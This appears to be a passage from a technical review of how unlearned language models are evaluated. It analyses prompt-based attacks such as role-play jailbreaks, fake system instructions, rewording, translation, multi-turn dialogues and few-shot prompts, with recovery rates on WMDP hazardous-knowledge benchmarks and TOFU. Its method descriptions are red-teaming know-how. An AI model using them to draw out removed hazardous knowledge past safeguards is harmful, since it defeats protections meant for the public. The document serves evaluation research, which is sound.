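In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) accept much more of this risk. Their attacking model receives the correct answer along with the question, and the search tries up to 4,220 prompts. On WMDP, the attacking model also receives the probability the target gives each option, so it can work against the most probable wrong one. On 100 biology questions, the search succeeded on 93% against a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to say that it doesn't know, compared with 32% for the plain query.

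Che and colleagues measured 70% for the base version of the same model on the full question set. With that as the ceiling, the recovery fraction is (93 − 32) ÷ (70 − 32), or about 160%. Some of the successes must have come from hints, the large number of attempts, or wording that pushed the model toward one option. The result doesn't show that the answer was stored in the model, but it does show that some prompt can make the model produce it, which may be enough for a copyright complaint.

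*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes this a general principle called minimal information injection. The paper warns that some tests put so much new information into a model that they teach it the material again.

### How large a difference has to be

Each answer is either right or wrong. If the probability of a right answer is p, a single answer has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent answers has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that. For a model that scores 30% on WMDP-Bio,

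√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 1,273) ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the measured score will be within two standard errors, or 2.6 points, of the score on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

When we compare two models, both scores are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference is √2 × 1.3, or 1.8 points. A gap of less than about 3.6 points could easily be chance. Under the best prompt attack that Che and colleagues found for each model, gradient difference scored 27%, representation rerouting 28% and TAR 29%. Those scores are too close to rank the three models. RMU at 34% and ELM at 38% recovered more than any of them.

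A tester who has the individual answers can compare the two scores more precisely, because both come from the same questions. Suppose an attack turns 100 wrong answers into right ones and 60 right answers into wrong ones. The net gain is 40 questions, or 3.1 points. Only the 160 changed answers contribute to the uncertainty, so the standard error is about √160 ÷ 1,273, or 1.0 point. The gain is about three standard errors, but a tester using the simpler calculation would have dismissed it.

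Small test sets allow only coarse comparisons. With 100 questions, a 30% success rate has a standard error of 4.6 points, and two models have to differ by about 13 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The success rates that Rybak and colleagues report for gradient difference and SimNPO on WMDP, 31% and 33%, are therefore too close to rank the two methods.

The recovery fraction is less certain than the scores it comes from because it divides one difference by another. In the example that gave 57%, its standard error is about 5 percentage points if each of the three scores comes from 1,273 questions. The error is much larger on the cybersecurity questions, even though there are 1,987 of them, because the drop in score is small. Diamant and colleagues measured 41.8% for the base Zephyr-7B and 30.4% for its RMU version, a loss of only 11 points. If an attack recovered half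 of that loss, the standard error of the fraction would be about 11 percentage points.

These figures cover only chance variation in which questions are in the test. They leave out differences between training runs, between settings of the same unlearning method, and between random starting points for an attack. Two research groups' RMU versions of the same Llama model differed by 20 points before any attack. A four-point gap between one RMU model and one NPO model may well be real for those models, but it is weak evidence of a difference between the methods.

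### The worst case has to include the plain query

Testers often run several attacks and report the highest score, because a real attacker would use whatever works best. Diamant and colleagues do this with an optimized prefix and two scripted dialogues. For the SimNPO version of Zephyr-7B, they report a worst case of 41.4% on the biology questions. But the same model scored 45.6% under the plain query, higher than under any of the three attacks, so the plain query was the true worst case.

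An attacker can always use the plain query, so the maximum has to include it. Otherwise the recovery fraction can be negative, here (41.4 − 45.6) ÷ (65.9 − 45.6), or −21%, instead of zero. The omission also makes SimNPO look better than it should. Its reported worst case was 41.4%, 6 points below OrthoGrad's 47.4%. Including the plain query shrinks the gap to 1.7 points, which is within sampling error. On the cybersecurity questions, SimNPO's reported worst case (33.5%) was also below its plain score (34.0%).

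Taking the highest score across several attacks also favors lucky results. If five attacks had no effect and their errors were independent, the best of them would still look about 1.5 points better than the plain query on WMDP-Bio. A tester can avoid this by choosing the strongest attack on one half of the questions and reporting its score on the other half.

Testers should also take the maximum over whole attacks, not over single questions. If a question counts as recovered when the plain query or any of three attacks produces the right answer, a model that guesses at random among four options each time would score 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, which is more than the base Zephyr-7B scores with its knowledge intact.

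### Marking open-ended answers

TOFU's questions about its invented authors are open-ended, so a person or a program must judge whether a response reveals the fact. The simplest way is to count shared words. ROUGE-L, a common overlap score, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with that of the texts.

Overlap scores can overstate or understate recovery. If the correct answer is "Her father worked as a florist" and the model responds "Her father worked as a baker", five of the six words match and ROUGE-L is 0.83, though the fact is wrong. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the opposite error. When asked what language an author writes in, an NPO model correctly answered that she mainly writes in English, but ROUGE-L was only 0.20 because the reference answer was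 a longer sentence.

The best scoring method depends on the form of the reference answers. For TOFU, where they are full sentences, Reisizadeh and colleagues use an entailment model, which is used to check whether the response implies the reference answer, or a larger language model as judge. For a benchmark of news articles whose reference answers are only a few keywords, they prefer an overlap score, which measures how many of the keywords appear in the response.

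Judge models usually score each response from 0 to 1, and the tester picks a threshold above which a response counts as a leak. Rybak and colleagues' judge classified responses scoring near 0.80 as not leaked, because they contained only traces of the answer. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) bases its attack on REBEL but counts every response scoring above 0.2 as a leak. The two papers' success rates are therefore not comparable, even for the same unlearning method on the same benchmark.

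Gupta and colleagues had a person check ten of the judge's decisions, and seven were right. In one error, the judge gave 0.739 to a response that named the wrong occupations for an author's parents. In another, it gave 0.190 to a response that stated the fact correctly. Because the wrong answer scored far higher than the right one, no threshold could have classified both correctly, and none would have classified more than eight of the ten correctly. Gupta and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.924 between the judge's scores and ROUGE-L over 1,280 responses. This is weak evidence that the judge is accurate, because a judge that rewards the right wording with the wrong fact would also correlate strongly with ROUGE-L.

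Gupta and colleagues' main result needs the same caution. Attacks succeeded between 72.8% and 84.3% of the time against four unlearned models, compared with 87.5% against the base model. But one attack did little more than repeat the original question and request a full factual answer, and it succeeded 77.5% of the time against NPO, above the 72.8% average for all eight attacks on that model. The paper doesn't report a plain-query score from the same judge, so there is no baseline for measuring recovery. A lenient threshold or incomplete unlearning could explain much of the success. The test also covers only 40 questions about two authors, too few to distinguish NPO's 72.8% from SimNPO's 74.7%.

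For questions in other languages, they switched to ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3, and only 33 of 1,116 responses passed, none of them in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. If the model answered in the language of the question and the reference answer was in English, even a correct answer would share almost no words with the reference.

### Repeated sampling and control models

Chat services usually choose each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same question can get a different answer each time. If a fact appears in 1% of responses, a single attempt will probably miss it. Over 128 independent attempts, the probability that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72%.

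Reisizadeh and colleagues measure this with leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing of k responses. They draw n = 200 responses to each question. If c of them leak the answer, the estimate is

leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. This is the chance that k responses picked at random from the 200 include at least one leak. It is more precise than drawing only k responses and checking whether any of them leaks.

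The results are easy to misread without a control model that never learned the facts. On TOFU, the control is the model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors. Reisizadeh and colleagues used the entailment model to detect leaks, and the table shows how often they found at least one about the forgotten authors.

| Model | 1 response | 128 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% |
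| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| Never trained on the forgotten authors | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% |

NPO's leak rate of 74.5% overstates its failure, because the control model "leaked" 62.2% of the answers without ever having seen them. Some questions, such as those about an author's gender, have few plausible answers, and each of the 128 attempts is another chance for a lucky guess or a mistake by the entailment model. Measured from the control, NPO kept (74.5 − 62.2) ÷ (88.6 − 62.2), or 47%, of the difference that training on those authors had made.

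Reisizadeh and colleagues' RULE method repeatedly samples the model's responses and adds the revealing ones to the forget set. The resulting model scores far *below* the control, so it does not behave as if it had never seen the authors. It may have stopped giving specific answers to these questions. If it instead gives specific answers but avoids the true one, its output depends on the truth, and by Deeb and Roger's definition the information is still in the model.

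Sampling settings also affect measured leakage. When Reisizadeh and colleagues restricted the model to its most probable tokens, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with more attempts, but it grew quickly when they lifted the restriction. Their later paper reports leakage over 64 responses without a control. In that paper, an RMU model leaked 96.7% of the TOFU answers, compared with 84.3% for the model before unlearning. Unlearning cannot have added knowledge of TOFU's fictitious authors, so the score must be measuring something other than knowledge.

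WMDP has no comparable control, because a tester would have to pretrain a second model without the hazardous material. Testers usually use the 25% guessing rate instead, but a model with good general knowledge of biology could beat that by reasoning alone.

### Models that fail at everything

Collapsed models can get excellent forgetting scores. Li, Wang and colleagues show a gradient-ascent model that answered a question about an author by repeating one word hundreds of times, yet got a perfect result on the three standard TOFU measures they checked. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested an NPO version of Zephyr-7B on WMDP. Its free-form answers were gibberish, so the judge found no leakage however often they sampled, and its multiple-choice score stayed at 26%. When they added a fifth option for not knowing the answer, the model chose it more than 90% of the time.

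Che and colleagues include such damage in a single unlearning score:

unlearning score = (loss on WMDP-Bio − loss of general ability) ÷ (base WMDP-Bio score − 25%)

General ability is a weighted average in which the conversation test MT-Bench counts for half and two multiple-choice tests count for a quarter each. A score of 1 means the model can only guess on WMDP-Bio but has lost no general ability. Representation rerouting scores 0.96. Gradient difference and TAR resisted prompt attacks about as well as representation rerouting, but they score 0.17 and 0.09 because the models they produce can barely hold a conversation.

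An attack prompt can also stop a model that otherwise works normally from answering properly, and general tests run without that prompt will miss this. Diamant and colleagues' safe biology questions offer a way to check for it. The SimNPO version of Zephyr-7B answered 67% of them correctly when they were asked alone, but only 25% when worked examples came first. Its equally poor score on hazardous questions after worked examples is therefore not evidence that it has forgotten the hazardous knowledge.

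## Reworded questions, role-play and dialogue

The simplest prompt-only attacks use ordinary English. An attacker can rephrase the question, ask the model to play a role, or lead up to the question over several turns. These attacks don't require the model's weights or worked examples. If such a prompt recovers the unlearned knowledge, any user of the model could recover it too.

### Early tests on Harry Potter

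Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, attacked the unlearned Llama-2 model that Eldan and Russinovich had released. They used the same familiarity measure, in which the model continues a passage about Harry Potter and GPT-4 grades the continuation from 0 to 3 by how much it reveals about the books beyond what the passage mentions. The familiarity score is the average after a grade of 3 is counted as 1, a grade of 2 as 0.2 and anything lower as 0. The unlearned model scored 0.09, 77% below the original model's score. Eldan and Russinovich had reported 0.007, possibly because an earlier version of GPT-4 did their grading, so scores from the two studies are not comparable.

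Lynch and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt:

- **Jailbreaks.** One prompt gave the model the role of an expert on the series, and another made a sentimental appeal for help. Both modestly raised the unlearned model's familiarity and narrowed its gap to the original model.
- **Supplied context.** The opening lines of the first book or a short summary of the series also raised familiarity and narrowed the gap. The summaries were meant to leave out the answers, but they name the main characters, the school and the villain. If the grader did not see the summary, a model could have gained points by repeating those names.
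- **Translation.** In Spanish and Russian, both models scored much lower than in English, and the unlearned model stayed below the original. The original did so poorly that there was little knowledge for the test to find.

The unlearned model always scored lower than the original on familiarity, but it did about as well when Lynch and colleagues tested both models on 1,239 trivia questions about the series, written by GPT-4. With two answer options, the unlearned model did almost as well as the original, and with short written answers it did slightly better. Choosing between A and B requires none of the vocabulary that the model had learned to avoid. This can't explain the short answers, which often require names. But Eldan and Russinovich had trained the model to continue passages, and the forgetting may not have carried over to answering questions.

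To and Le (2025), in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, replaced handwritten prompts with an automated search called LURK. It adds a string to each prompt and repeatedly changes the string's tokens to make the model more likely to begin its response with a chosen phrase. After each change, GPT-4o mini checks the response for names and terms that are unique to the series and were not in the original prompt. The search stops as soon as GPT-4o mini finds one.

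In models unlearned with Eldan and Russinovich's method, the share of prompts that produced such a reference rose from 22.7% to 67.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 15.5% to 53.4% for Llama-2-13B. To and Le also tested task vectors, a method that fine-tunes a copy of the model on the books and then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. For Llama-2-13B unlearned this way, the share rose from 29.1% to 79.7%.

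Some of these figures are too high to be recovered knowledge alone. Without an added string, the base Llama-3.1-8B leaked on only 54.6% of prompts, so 67.3% amounts to a recovery fraction of 140%. To and Le did not run the search on the base models. Their example of a target phrase also contains Harry Potter's name, which the checker counts as a leak if the prompt did not mention it. A string could therefore succeed by forcing the model to print the target. Some responses contained other details, such as the nickname of a potion, but the leakage rates do not separate these from forced output. To measure forget quality, To and Le used a model that was not pretrained on the books. Running the search on that model would have shown how often the method produces false leaks.

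They also applied gradient ascent and NPO, but both destroyed the models' ability to write, and the paper gives no leakage rates for either.

### Rewording hazardous questions

Jang and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP-Bio, using models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families. They rewrote the questions as conversations or poems, removed the technical terms, replaced those terms with variables, or put irrelevant English text in front. The unlearning methods were RMU, RMU with LAT, representation rerouting, ELM, TAR, gradient difference, the projection-based PullBack & proJect (PB&J), and representation noising (RepNoise), which pushes activations on harmful text toward random noise.

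Accuracy hardly changed for RMU, representation rerouting or PB&J, and all three kept most of their general ability on a shortened version of MMLU. It also stayed low for TAR, gradient difference, RepNoise and RMU with LAT, but these models did worse than their base models on the general test, so part of their resistance may come from broader damage to the models. Some prompts made a large difference only for ELM, and the most effective of these used foreign-language text.

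The RMU result is relevant to the idea that RMU works as a topic detector. If the detector depended on technical terms in the question, removing them should have let the model answer some questions. Jang and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the correct answer from the model's activations, and found no meaningful information in the RMU model. However, even the base model may be unable to answer a question without its technical terms. The answer options could also have triggered the detector by themselves if they kept their technical wording.

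### Different routes to the same fact

Rewording matters much more when the forget set consists of a few specific facts. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, built a benchmark called SUITE from four subjects that models learn about in pretraining: the *Challenger* disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each has 25 facts, and the benchmark approaches every fact in three ways:

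- A direct question names the subject and asks for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff the *Challenger* broke apart.
- A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the subject, such as which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.
- An indirect question asks for the fact without naming the subject, for example by referring to the disaster of January 1986.

Each question also has ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions. Different language models wrote the training versions and the test versions. A fact counts as forgotten only if no answer to a test version reveals it, according to a judge model.

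Peleg and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to unlearn the *Challenger* disaster using only direct questions in the forget set. They then repeated this with SUITE's training data, which add reverse questions and a more varied retain set. Indirect questions appear only in the test. The table shows the percentage of the 25 facts that the models still revealed.

| Model | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any question | Any question, after SUITE training |
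|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 12% | 8% | 16% | 4% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% | 96% | 12% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For NPO, the training data mattered more than how an attacker worded the question. After unlearning with direct questions, the model could still answer nearly every reverse question, but adding reverse questions to the forget set reduced that share to zero. This is expected, because the NPO loss lowers an answer's probability only after the training prompts.

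The reverse questions are weaker evidence about the individual facts because nearly all of them can have the same answer. A model might name the *Challenger* because it recognizes a shuttle disaster, even if it no longer knows the detail in the question. The indirect questions don't have this problem, and RMU did by far the worst on them.

SUITE's training data did not help RMU. Training RMU harder lowered the worst-case figure only to 76%, and by then the model's MMLU score was 23.5%, no better than guessing. Peleg and colleagues also found a sign that RMU's detector was responding to the capitalized word "Challenger". After unlearning with direct questions, the RMU model wrote gibberish in reply to ten harmless questions containing the word, including one about a car and one about an ocean trench. It gave readable answers when they wrote the word with a lowercase "c".

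This is very different from RMU's stability on WMDP-Bio. WMDP-Bio's forget set is a large collection of biology papers, so a detector has many terms to respond to, and a reworded question will probably still contain some of them. When the forget set covers a single event, the detector can rely on the event's name, which an indirect question leaves out.

Peleg and colleagues also wrote ten adversarial versions of each direct question, none of which appeared in training. These included role-play, riddles, false premises, scrambled words, altered letters and translations into French and Spanish. The researchers tested the five best methods, which did not include RMU, on three models that had each unlearned the four subjects one after another. Adding the adversarial versions to the worst case raised the share of facts revealed by at most 2 percentage points, or two of the 100 facts. When the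 models unlearned all four subjects at once, the increase reached 5 points in one case.

These small increases do not mean that the models resist every change of wording, because the worst case already included all the paraphrased, reverse and indirect questions. The NPO version of Llama revealed 5% of the facts in response to direct questions, 3% in response to the adversarial versions and 29% in response to all the ordinary questions combined. The adversarial versions were also weak attacks, drawing only 64% of the facts from the base model, compared with 71% for direct questions. Some of the disguises probably made the question harder to understand.

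Gibberish also kept leakage low. With gradient difference, 84% of the Llama model's responses to questions about the forgotten subjects were gibberish, although its MMLU score was almost unchanged. JensUn++, proposed by Peleg and colleagues, avoids gibberish by training the model to give a fluent refusal, and the resulting Llama model revealed 3% of the facts in the worst case.

A version that learned to refuse only at the start of its answer still revealed 48% of the *Challenger* facts in the worst case, even though its training loss was nearly zero. Also training the model to break off and refuse partway through the correct answer reduced that figure to zero.

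### Two conflicting results for NPO

Gupta and colleagues started from the same Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct model but found much more leakage on TOFU. Their attacks succeeded 73% of the time against NPO and 84% against RMU, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. Peleg and colleagues' adversarial questions revealed 3% of the facts from their NPO model and 64% from its base model. Gupta and colleagues' attacks use eight styles, including role-play, claims of authority, fake system instructions and requests to complete a text. A second language model writes each prompt and revises it if the attack fails.

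The forget sets explain part of this difference. Gupta and colleagues' models unlearned from 40 question-and-answer pairs, while SUITE supplies many wordings of each question, and the *Challenger* experiment shows how much varied wording can help NPO. Gupta and colleagues also use a stronger attack, revising failed prompts and trying again, while Peleg and colleagues use fixed rewrites. But neither factor explains why little more than the plain question usually succeeded against NPO, so incomplete unlearning or lenient scoring probably contributed too.

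The judge has a low threshold of 0.2, and it also sometimes gives a high score to a false statement that follows the right sentence pattern. NPO models typically give this kind of answer, so the judge may be especially unreliable for NPO and similar methods.

Some answers are also easy to guess. In the paper's main example of a successful attack, the SimNPO model gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model never trained on this author might well give the same answer. Gupta and colleagues did not attack a model trained without the two authors, so their results do not show how many successes were guesses.

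However, guessing cannot explain all of the successes. One NPO response exactly reproduced a 27-word sentence from the training data. If the successes came mainly from easy questions, the same questions should produce leaks under every method, but the correlations between the methods' leakage scores were weak (−0.02 to 0.29). Random errors by the judge would also weaken these correlations. Some of the knowledge clearly survived unlearning, but the 73–84% success rates do not reliably measure how much.

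### Asking the model to reconsider

A follow-up message can work better than a disguised question. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) asked unlearned models the WMDP-Bio questions and then asked for a second answer in one of three ways. They asked the model to reconsider, told it when its answer was wrong, or told it when its answer was wrong and prevented it from choosing the same option again.

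Telling a model that it was wrong gives away information. A model that guesses gets 25% of the questions right at first. If the tester corrects it only when it is wrong, it then has three options left for the other 75%, and its expected score rises to

25% + 75% × 1/3 = 50%

The NPO version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 69.7% after such corrections, well above 50%, but the increase from 24.9% greatly overstates the recovery. The request to reconsider reveals nothing about the correct answer. Its results in the table are percentages of all questions. The last column covers only questions that the model first got wrong. It shows how often the model then chose correctly from the remaining three options, where guessing would score 33%.

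| Model | First answer | After reconsidering | Wrong option excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 66.9% | 65.5% | 48.9% |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 25.0% | 41.5% | 67.5% |
| Llama, NPO | 24.9% | 47.8% | 60.3% |
| Llama, RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 36.8% |
| Zephyr, base | 62.8% | 55.3% | 51.4% |
| Zephyr, gradient ascent | 24.9% | 28.9% | 62.2% |
| Zephyr, NPO | 24.7% | 25.1% | 59.1% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 32.1% | 29.2% | 34.9% |

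Simply asking Llama to reconsider recovered about 54% of what NPO had removed. The base model's score fell slightly after the same request, so the prompt does not improve test performance in general.

On Zephyr, NPO seems to have resisted only because the model rarely changed its answer, doing so on just 1.2% of the questions. When Pan and Wang excluded its first choice, it picked the right option 59% of the time. One likely explanation is that this model chose the same letter for nearly every question. Its initial score of 24.67% exactly matches the score Diamant and colleagues reported for several models that probably did this. A fixed first choice would hide the model's knowledge, but its ranking of the other three options could still depend on the question. Excluding an option during generation goes slightly beyond a text-only attack, though a user could try something similar by deleting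 that option from the question.

The base models have lower scores in the last column because they lacked the knowledge to answer most of the questions they first got wrong. The unlearned models also got many questions wrong that their base models could answer, so their higher scores do not mean that they had more knowledge.

RMU is the exception on both models. Pan and Wang suggest that its stability may reflect rigidity, since the RMU models seldom changed their answers when told they were wrong. But rigidity can't explain the last column, where the model had to choose another option and RMU still scored close to 33%. RMU's disruption of the model's processing seems to persist on a second attempt, although an optimized string can bypass it.

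Pan and Wang also trained GA and NPO models at higher learning rates. This stronger unlearning reduced recovery, but the models also almost stopped changing their answers.

### Longer conversations

In a second experiment, Pan and Wang had a simulated user talk with the model before the test question. The user asked multiple-choice or open-ended questions about either hazardous biology or sociology, and gave the right answer whenever the model was wrong. The multiple-choice conversations therefore also served as worked examples of the task. But even open-ended sociology questions, which differ from the test in both subject and format, partly restored the Llama models' accuracy. Zephyr's accuracy recovered mainly after multiple-choice conversations, especially those about biology. With RMU, hazardous material earlier in the conversation could also worsen the model's later responses, as expected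 if that material triggers the noise.

Diamant and colleagues tested two scripted dialogues in their benchmark, which they call WMDP++. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and moves step by step toward the target, and Dialogue Injection places an invented earlier conversation before the question. Most of the unlearned models stayed near chance, but the ELM version of Zephyr-7B rose from 26.6% to 54.1%. The base model scored 65.9%, so the recovery fraction is

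(54.1 − 26.6) ÷ (65.9 − 26.6) = 70%

A dialogue in which an expert answer comes naturally next could plausibly override ELM's training to write like a novice. But the noise that RMU adds would still disrupt the final question.

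## Few-shot examples and supplied context

A few-shot prompt puts several solved questions before the one the attacker wants answered. Language models can pick up patterns from these examples without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. The attack takes little effort, since anyone who can type a question can add examples, but its results are harder to interpret because examples can help a model in three different ways.

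### What examples can do

Suppose a base model has learned about Orrin Skerry, an invented island whose lighthouse dates from 1862, and a developer then makes it forget the island. A tester asks for the year of the lighthouse, offers four options and gets a wrong answer or gibberish. The tester could then try putting one of these texts before the question:

- **Format.** Five multiple-choice questions about cooking, each followed by the correct letter, show the model that it should reply with a single letter.
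- **Topic.** Five solved questions about the island's ferry, birds and harbor also signal that the subject is Orrin Skerry and that the answers are accurate.
- **Facts.** A passage about the island states that builders finished the lighthouse in 1862.

A model that had never encountered the island could answer correctly after reading the passage, so a correct answer there shows only that the model can read. That model would still have to guess after the cooking questions or the ferry questions, so if the unlearned model does better than guessing after either set, it has kept some of the knowledge.

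A real prompt can fit more than one of these categories. A solved question about the ferry might mention that the service began a year after the lighthouse opened, and in technical subjects one answer often narrows down another. The Harry Potter summaries that Lynch and colleagues supplied had this problem because they named characters as well as indicating the topic.

### When supplied knowledge counts as a failure

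Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that supplied context undermines unlearning as a way to control what a model can do. Their title is their word for putting removed knowledge back through the prompt. If M is the base model, M̂ the unlearned model and X̂ the forbidden material, the attacker wants a prompt for which

M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂)

They illustrate the argument with animals. Suppose a model defines a cat as something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a big, striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, a user can still describe a tiger as a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers as before. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove a concept such as "striped", which would damage the model's knowledge of zebras.

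Better unlearning would not solve the problem, because a model that had never seen a tiger in its training data would have the same weakness. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers. They expect filters to be imperfect too, partly because whether a query is harmful can depend on its context. Developers could also train the model to refuse to discuss a subject, but they would have to foresee the harmful uses, and users could learn from a refusal which recipes are dangerous.

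The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiments. How much the argument matters in practice depends on how much information the user has to supply. A user can describe a tiger in one sentence, but if a dangerous procedure depended on hundreds of obscure details, someone who could type them all in would have less need of the model, and unlearning would still hinder everyone else.

Whether such an answer counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the unlearning. Shumailov and colleagues limit their argument to preventing harmful uses and exclude privacy. If the purpose is to stop a model from helping with weapons, a useful answer is a bad outcome wherever the facts came from, but it is not evidence that the unlearning method left those facts in the weights. If the model was unlearned to honor a deletion request, it is not a failure for it to summarize a record the user has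 just pasted in.

*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a defect if a model that has unlearned private or copyrighted text can't use facts supplied in the prompt. The researchers made two models forget ten TOFU authors, then asked about those authors with and without the answer in the prompt. One of their methods, UNDIAL, trains the model toward adjusted probabilities for the forget text instead of penalizing that text. The table shows scores from a judge model, where 1 is best.

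| Method | Gemma-2B, question only | Gemma-2B, answer supplied | Qwen3-8B, question only | Qwen3-8B, answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.97 |

The RMU models could rarely repeat a fact stated in the prompt. A model that had never seen the authors could have read the answer there, so RMU does not imitate such a model. Because the RMU models usually fail even when the prompt contains the answer, their failure after a few examples is weak evidence about whether the answer is still in their weights.

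Peng and colleagues fixed most of the problem by adding a third term to the training loss. It penalizes differences between the unlearned model's predictions and the base model's when the prompt contains the relevant passage. This raised scores to at least 0.95 for every method when the prompt supplied the answer. When the prompt contained only the question, scores barely changed for RMU and UNDIAL but rose by 0.06 for NPO, so NPO forgot slightly less.

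### Five-shot prompts that teach the format

Doshi and Stickland ran one of the early few-shot tests. They applied RMU and LLMU to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their version of LLMU combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for departing from the base model's predictions on the retain set. They trained some models to unlearn the WMDP subjects and used Wikipedia articles to make others unlearn biology in general.

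The five examples came from unrelated parts of MMLU, such as law, mathematics and physics, and each ended with the letter of the correct answer. They could show the model the answer format but were unlikely to supply the missing facts. Doshi and Stickland also tried translations, filler text and several kinds of rewording, about 40 prompts in all, and reported the best one for each model. A five-shot prompt worked best in the five cases below.

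Doshi and Stickland counted missing answers as wrong when calculating overall accuracy, and separately reported accuracy on the questions the model answered. Dividing overall accuracy by the second figure gives the approximate share of questions answered. The last column scores unanswered questions at 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

| Model and test | Subject of examples | Reported score | Share answered | Score with guesses added |
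|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr LLMU, general biology | Physics | 7% → 26% | 16% → 48% | 28% → 39% |
| Llama LLMU, general biology | Chemistry | 12% → 40% | 20% → 62% | 32% → 49% |
| Llama RMU, general biology | Jurisprudence | 14% → 38% | 40% → 89% | 29% → 40% |
| Llama RMU, WMDP-Bio | Mathematics | 11% → 21% | 36% → 70% | 27% → 29% |
| Zephyr RMU, WMDP cybersecurity | Law | 11% → 24% | 27% → 65% | 29% → 33% |

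Much of each reported gain came from getting the model to answer at all. Doshi and Stickland had tuned the unlearning until the plain-query score fell below 20%. A score that far below chance usually means the model gave many invalid answers, which few-shot examples could fix.

Formatting is only part of the explanation, however. After five chemistry examples, the Llama LLMU model answered about three times as many biology questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 57% to 64%. If it had guessed on all the additional questions, accuracy would have fallen to about 36%, so the model still had a good deal of biological knowledge. With guesses added for unanswered questions, its recovery fraction is (49 − 32) ÷ (70 − 32), or about 45%.

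The evidence of recovery is much weaker on WMDP. The two-point gain on WMDP-Bio is within sampling error, and choosing the best of about 40 prompts could explain much of the four-point gain on cybersecurity. Other prompts produced large relative gains from very low scores. For instance, removing technical terms raised the Llama RMU model's cybersecurity score from 6.0% to 16.4%, which is still below chance. No prompt beat the plain query for Zephyr LLMU on cybersecurity.

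### Examples from near and far

In WMDP++, Diamant and colleagues varied the subject of the examples by putting solved questions from one of three sources before each WMDP-Bio question. Target examples came from WMDP-Bio, boundary examples from their own set of safe, expert-level biology questions, and general-biology examples from the high-school and college biology sections of MMLU. They expected that examples closer to the forget set might help the model recover its original knowledge. Target examples also simulate a user who already has some hazardous knowledge and wants more.

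The examples gave each answer in words, without options, while the final question had four lettered options, so the examples showed the model the topic more than the format. Diamant and colleagues scored by logits, so invalid answers could not lower the scores.

| Model | Plain query | Target examples | Boundary examples | General-biology examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 69.1% | 70.9% | 70.2% | 67.6% |
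| Llama, RMU | 25.0% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| Llama, ELM | 33.2% | 29.6% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Llama, NPO | 29.5% | 24.7% | 25.7% | 26.5% |
| Llama, SimNPO | 26.1% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| Llama, OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.8% |
| Zephyr, base | 65.9% | 65.0% | 64.2% | 63.6% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.7% | 24.9% | 24.4% | 28.6% |
| Zephyr, ELM | 26.6% | 39.7% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| Zephyr, NPO | 25.3% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
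| Zephyr, SimNPO | 45.6% | 26.6% | 26.8% | 26.7% |
| Zephyr, OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 26.6% | 26.6% | 28.8% |

For RMU, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad, few-shot examples either made no difference or lowered the score toward 25%. For ELM on Zephyr, however, general-biology examples raised the score from 26.6% to 55.8%, a recovery fraction of 74%. This is slightly above the model's reported worst case, because Diamant and colleagues left few-shot prompts out of that figure.

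ELM's score generally rose as Diamant and colleagues added examples, then dipped slightly at the highest counts, while the other methods' scores stayed flat. ELM showed no comparable recovery on the cybersecurity questions.

The ELM model improved most with the examples least like the forget set. Ordinary biology questions with correct answers may lead the model to answer as an expert without triggering the novice role that ELM trains. But the examples may not need to be about biology, since the irrelevant Hindi text that Jang and colleagues used was about as effective on the same model. Testing it with solved questions from another field, such as accounting, would show how much the subject contributes.

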